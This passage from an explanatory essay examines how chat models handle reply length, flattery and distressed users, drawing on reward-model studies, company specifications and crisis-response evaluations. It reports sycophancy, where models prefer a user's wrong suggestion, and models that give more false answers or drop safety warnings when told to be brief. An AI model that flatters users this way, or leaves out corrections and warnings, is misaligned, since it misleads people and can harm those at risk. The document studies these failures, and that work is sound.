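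Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly without help, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement made them less likely to agree with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. This makes sense because a user's suggestion is often good evidence of the right answer. The agreement penalty avoids this problem only where developers know that the user is wrong.

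### What companies tell their models

Companies also write rules for how their models should behave. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should give thorough answers and be willing to do laborious tasks, but avoid redundant text, which wastes the user's time. The spec sets no word limit. Its rule on flattery is firmer. The facts in an answer shouldn't change with the wording of the question, and a model reviewing someone's work should criticize it honestly instead of just praising it.

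In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage reliance that isn't in the person's interest. Claude may offer emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other people to turn to. Anthropic also treats needless caveats and unrequested moralising as faults.

Anthropic's system prompts are more specific about layout. In the one it published for the Claude 4 models in May 2025, Anthropic told them not to use lists in casual, empathetic or advice-driven conversations and not to open with praise for the user's question. It also told them that a few sentences could be enough. In a later version, it advised against asking more than one question per reply. The long reply to the woman whose mother has dementia would break most of these rules.

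These prompts apply to Anthropic's own apps and not to its programming interface, so they wouldn't have affected the Claude replies that Fonseca and colleagues measured.

### Settings, and the return of GPT-4o

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI gave software developers a verbosity setting with three levels. By the end of the year, ChatGPT users could choose a personality such as "Efficient" or "Friendly", and separately adjust its warmth, its enthusiasm and how often it used headings, lists and emojis. These settings help people who know what they like. But a setting carries over between conversations, and the same person may want a full explanation of a lease in the morning and two kind sentences at night.

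OpenAI also meant GPT-5 to flatter less. It reported that the rate of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. At launch, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users objected. Some described losing a companion, and some complained that the new model's replies were short and cold. OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. It also made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said it found no increase in sycophancy in its tests.

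OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share amounted to hundreds of thousands of people.

The protests are good evidence that people valued the model's manner and that taking it away suddenly can hurt them, but not that its agreement was good for them, since the people in Moore and colleagues' chat logs often liked the agreement they got too. The conflict experiments suggest that warmth and agreement are partly separable, but Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that training for one can increase the other.

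### Measured changes in replies to distress

In October 2025, OpenAI reported on a GPT-5 update it had prepared with help from more than 170 clinicians. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model met the company's standard 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good reply is uncertain.

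Anthropic published similar tests that December. When a single message showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, both its older and newer models responded appropriately more than 97% of the time. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 56% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 86%. Single-message tests alone would have shown almost none of that improvement.

These large gains suggest that targeted training can change how models respond to people at risk. But each company measured its models against its own standard, and the headline figures don't measure reply length or what happened to the people who received the replies.

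### Why "be brief" isn't enough

Telling chat models to be brief, the obvious fix for wordiness, has drawbacks, including lower factual accuracy. In 2025 Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems, found that instructions to answer concisely made most of the models it tested more likely to give false information. In the worst cases, resistance to such errors fell by 20%. Correcting a false premise makes an answer longer, so if someone asks for a brief explanation of why Japan won the Second World War, the shortest fluent answer leaves the mistake uncorrected.

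Short answers can also leave out safety information. Someone on warfarin who asks about taking ibuprofen should be told that it's best not to, but also that black stools or unusual bruising could mean bleeding, particularly if they have already taken some. A fixed penalty per token applies equally to that warning and to padding, so the warning survives only if the reward model scores it highly enough. A length penalty could also discourage expressions of uncertainty. In Fein and colleagues' tests, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer already lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and a penalty for length would discourage such phrases further.

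A brief reply may also seem cold, as it did to some of the people Luo and colleagues surveyed.

An instruction to be brief doesn't specify when brevity is right, and Qi's test of prompting for minimal responses didn't cover that. A model needs examples of when to write short replies and when to write longer ones, such as two sentences for a frightened message and ten for a medication question. It also needs to see whole conversations, because a short first reply is often good only if the second one uses what the person says next.

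A more promising instruction might be to put the most important thing first and offer the rest. A reader who stops after two sentences would then have what they need most. The model would still have to judge what is most important, but it wouldn't have to guess how much the reader can read.

### What a reply in a crisis has to do

The World Health Organization's 2011 guide to psychological first aid sums up the task as "look, listen and link". Helpers check for danger and urgent needs, listen to the person, and connect them with support. A chat model has to do something similar without seeing the person, and in a few sentences, where each aim leaves less room for the others. Listening calls for a short reply with little advice, but checking for danger requires questions, and connecting the person with support requires information, which may be a phone number they didn't ask for.

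The sharpest disagreement is over whether models should ask distressed users about suicide. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found no evidence that asking people about suicide makes them more suicidal, and Belli and colleagues' test gives models credit for confirming a risk they have noticed. But in system prompts from early 2026, Anthropic told Claude to avoid safety-assessment questions, express its concern directly and offer resources. That approach has some merit. A clinician who asks whether someone has a plan can act on the answer, while a chat model can't visit, call a relative or check on the person tomorrow, and a list of screening questions may feel like an interrogation. But "I can't do this any more" could be about a job or about being alive. A model that doesn't ask has to treat everyone who writes it as suicidal or risk missing those who are, so asking one plain question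 seems better.

When the danger is clear, the reply should open with one line on how to get help, as one of the therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study recommended. That line shouldn't be the whole reply. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should help the person feel heard, give crisis resources where they apply and advise the person to stay safe, without implying that it wants to end the conversation.

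Product design can reduce how much a reply has to contain. In December 2025 Anthropic described a small model that scans conversations in the Claude app for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with helplines for the user's country. The reply can then be short and attentive, since the banner shows the person where to find help. The detector may miss someone who writes indirectly, so the chat model still has to be able to give a helpline number.

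The woman whose mother has dementia shows no sign of being suicidal, and a helpline number would probably feel like a brush-off. The urgent part of her message is her plan to resign tomorrow, so a reply should ask her to wait. It can leave the power of attorney and the grab rails for later.
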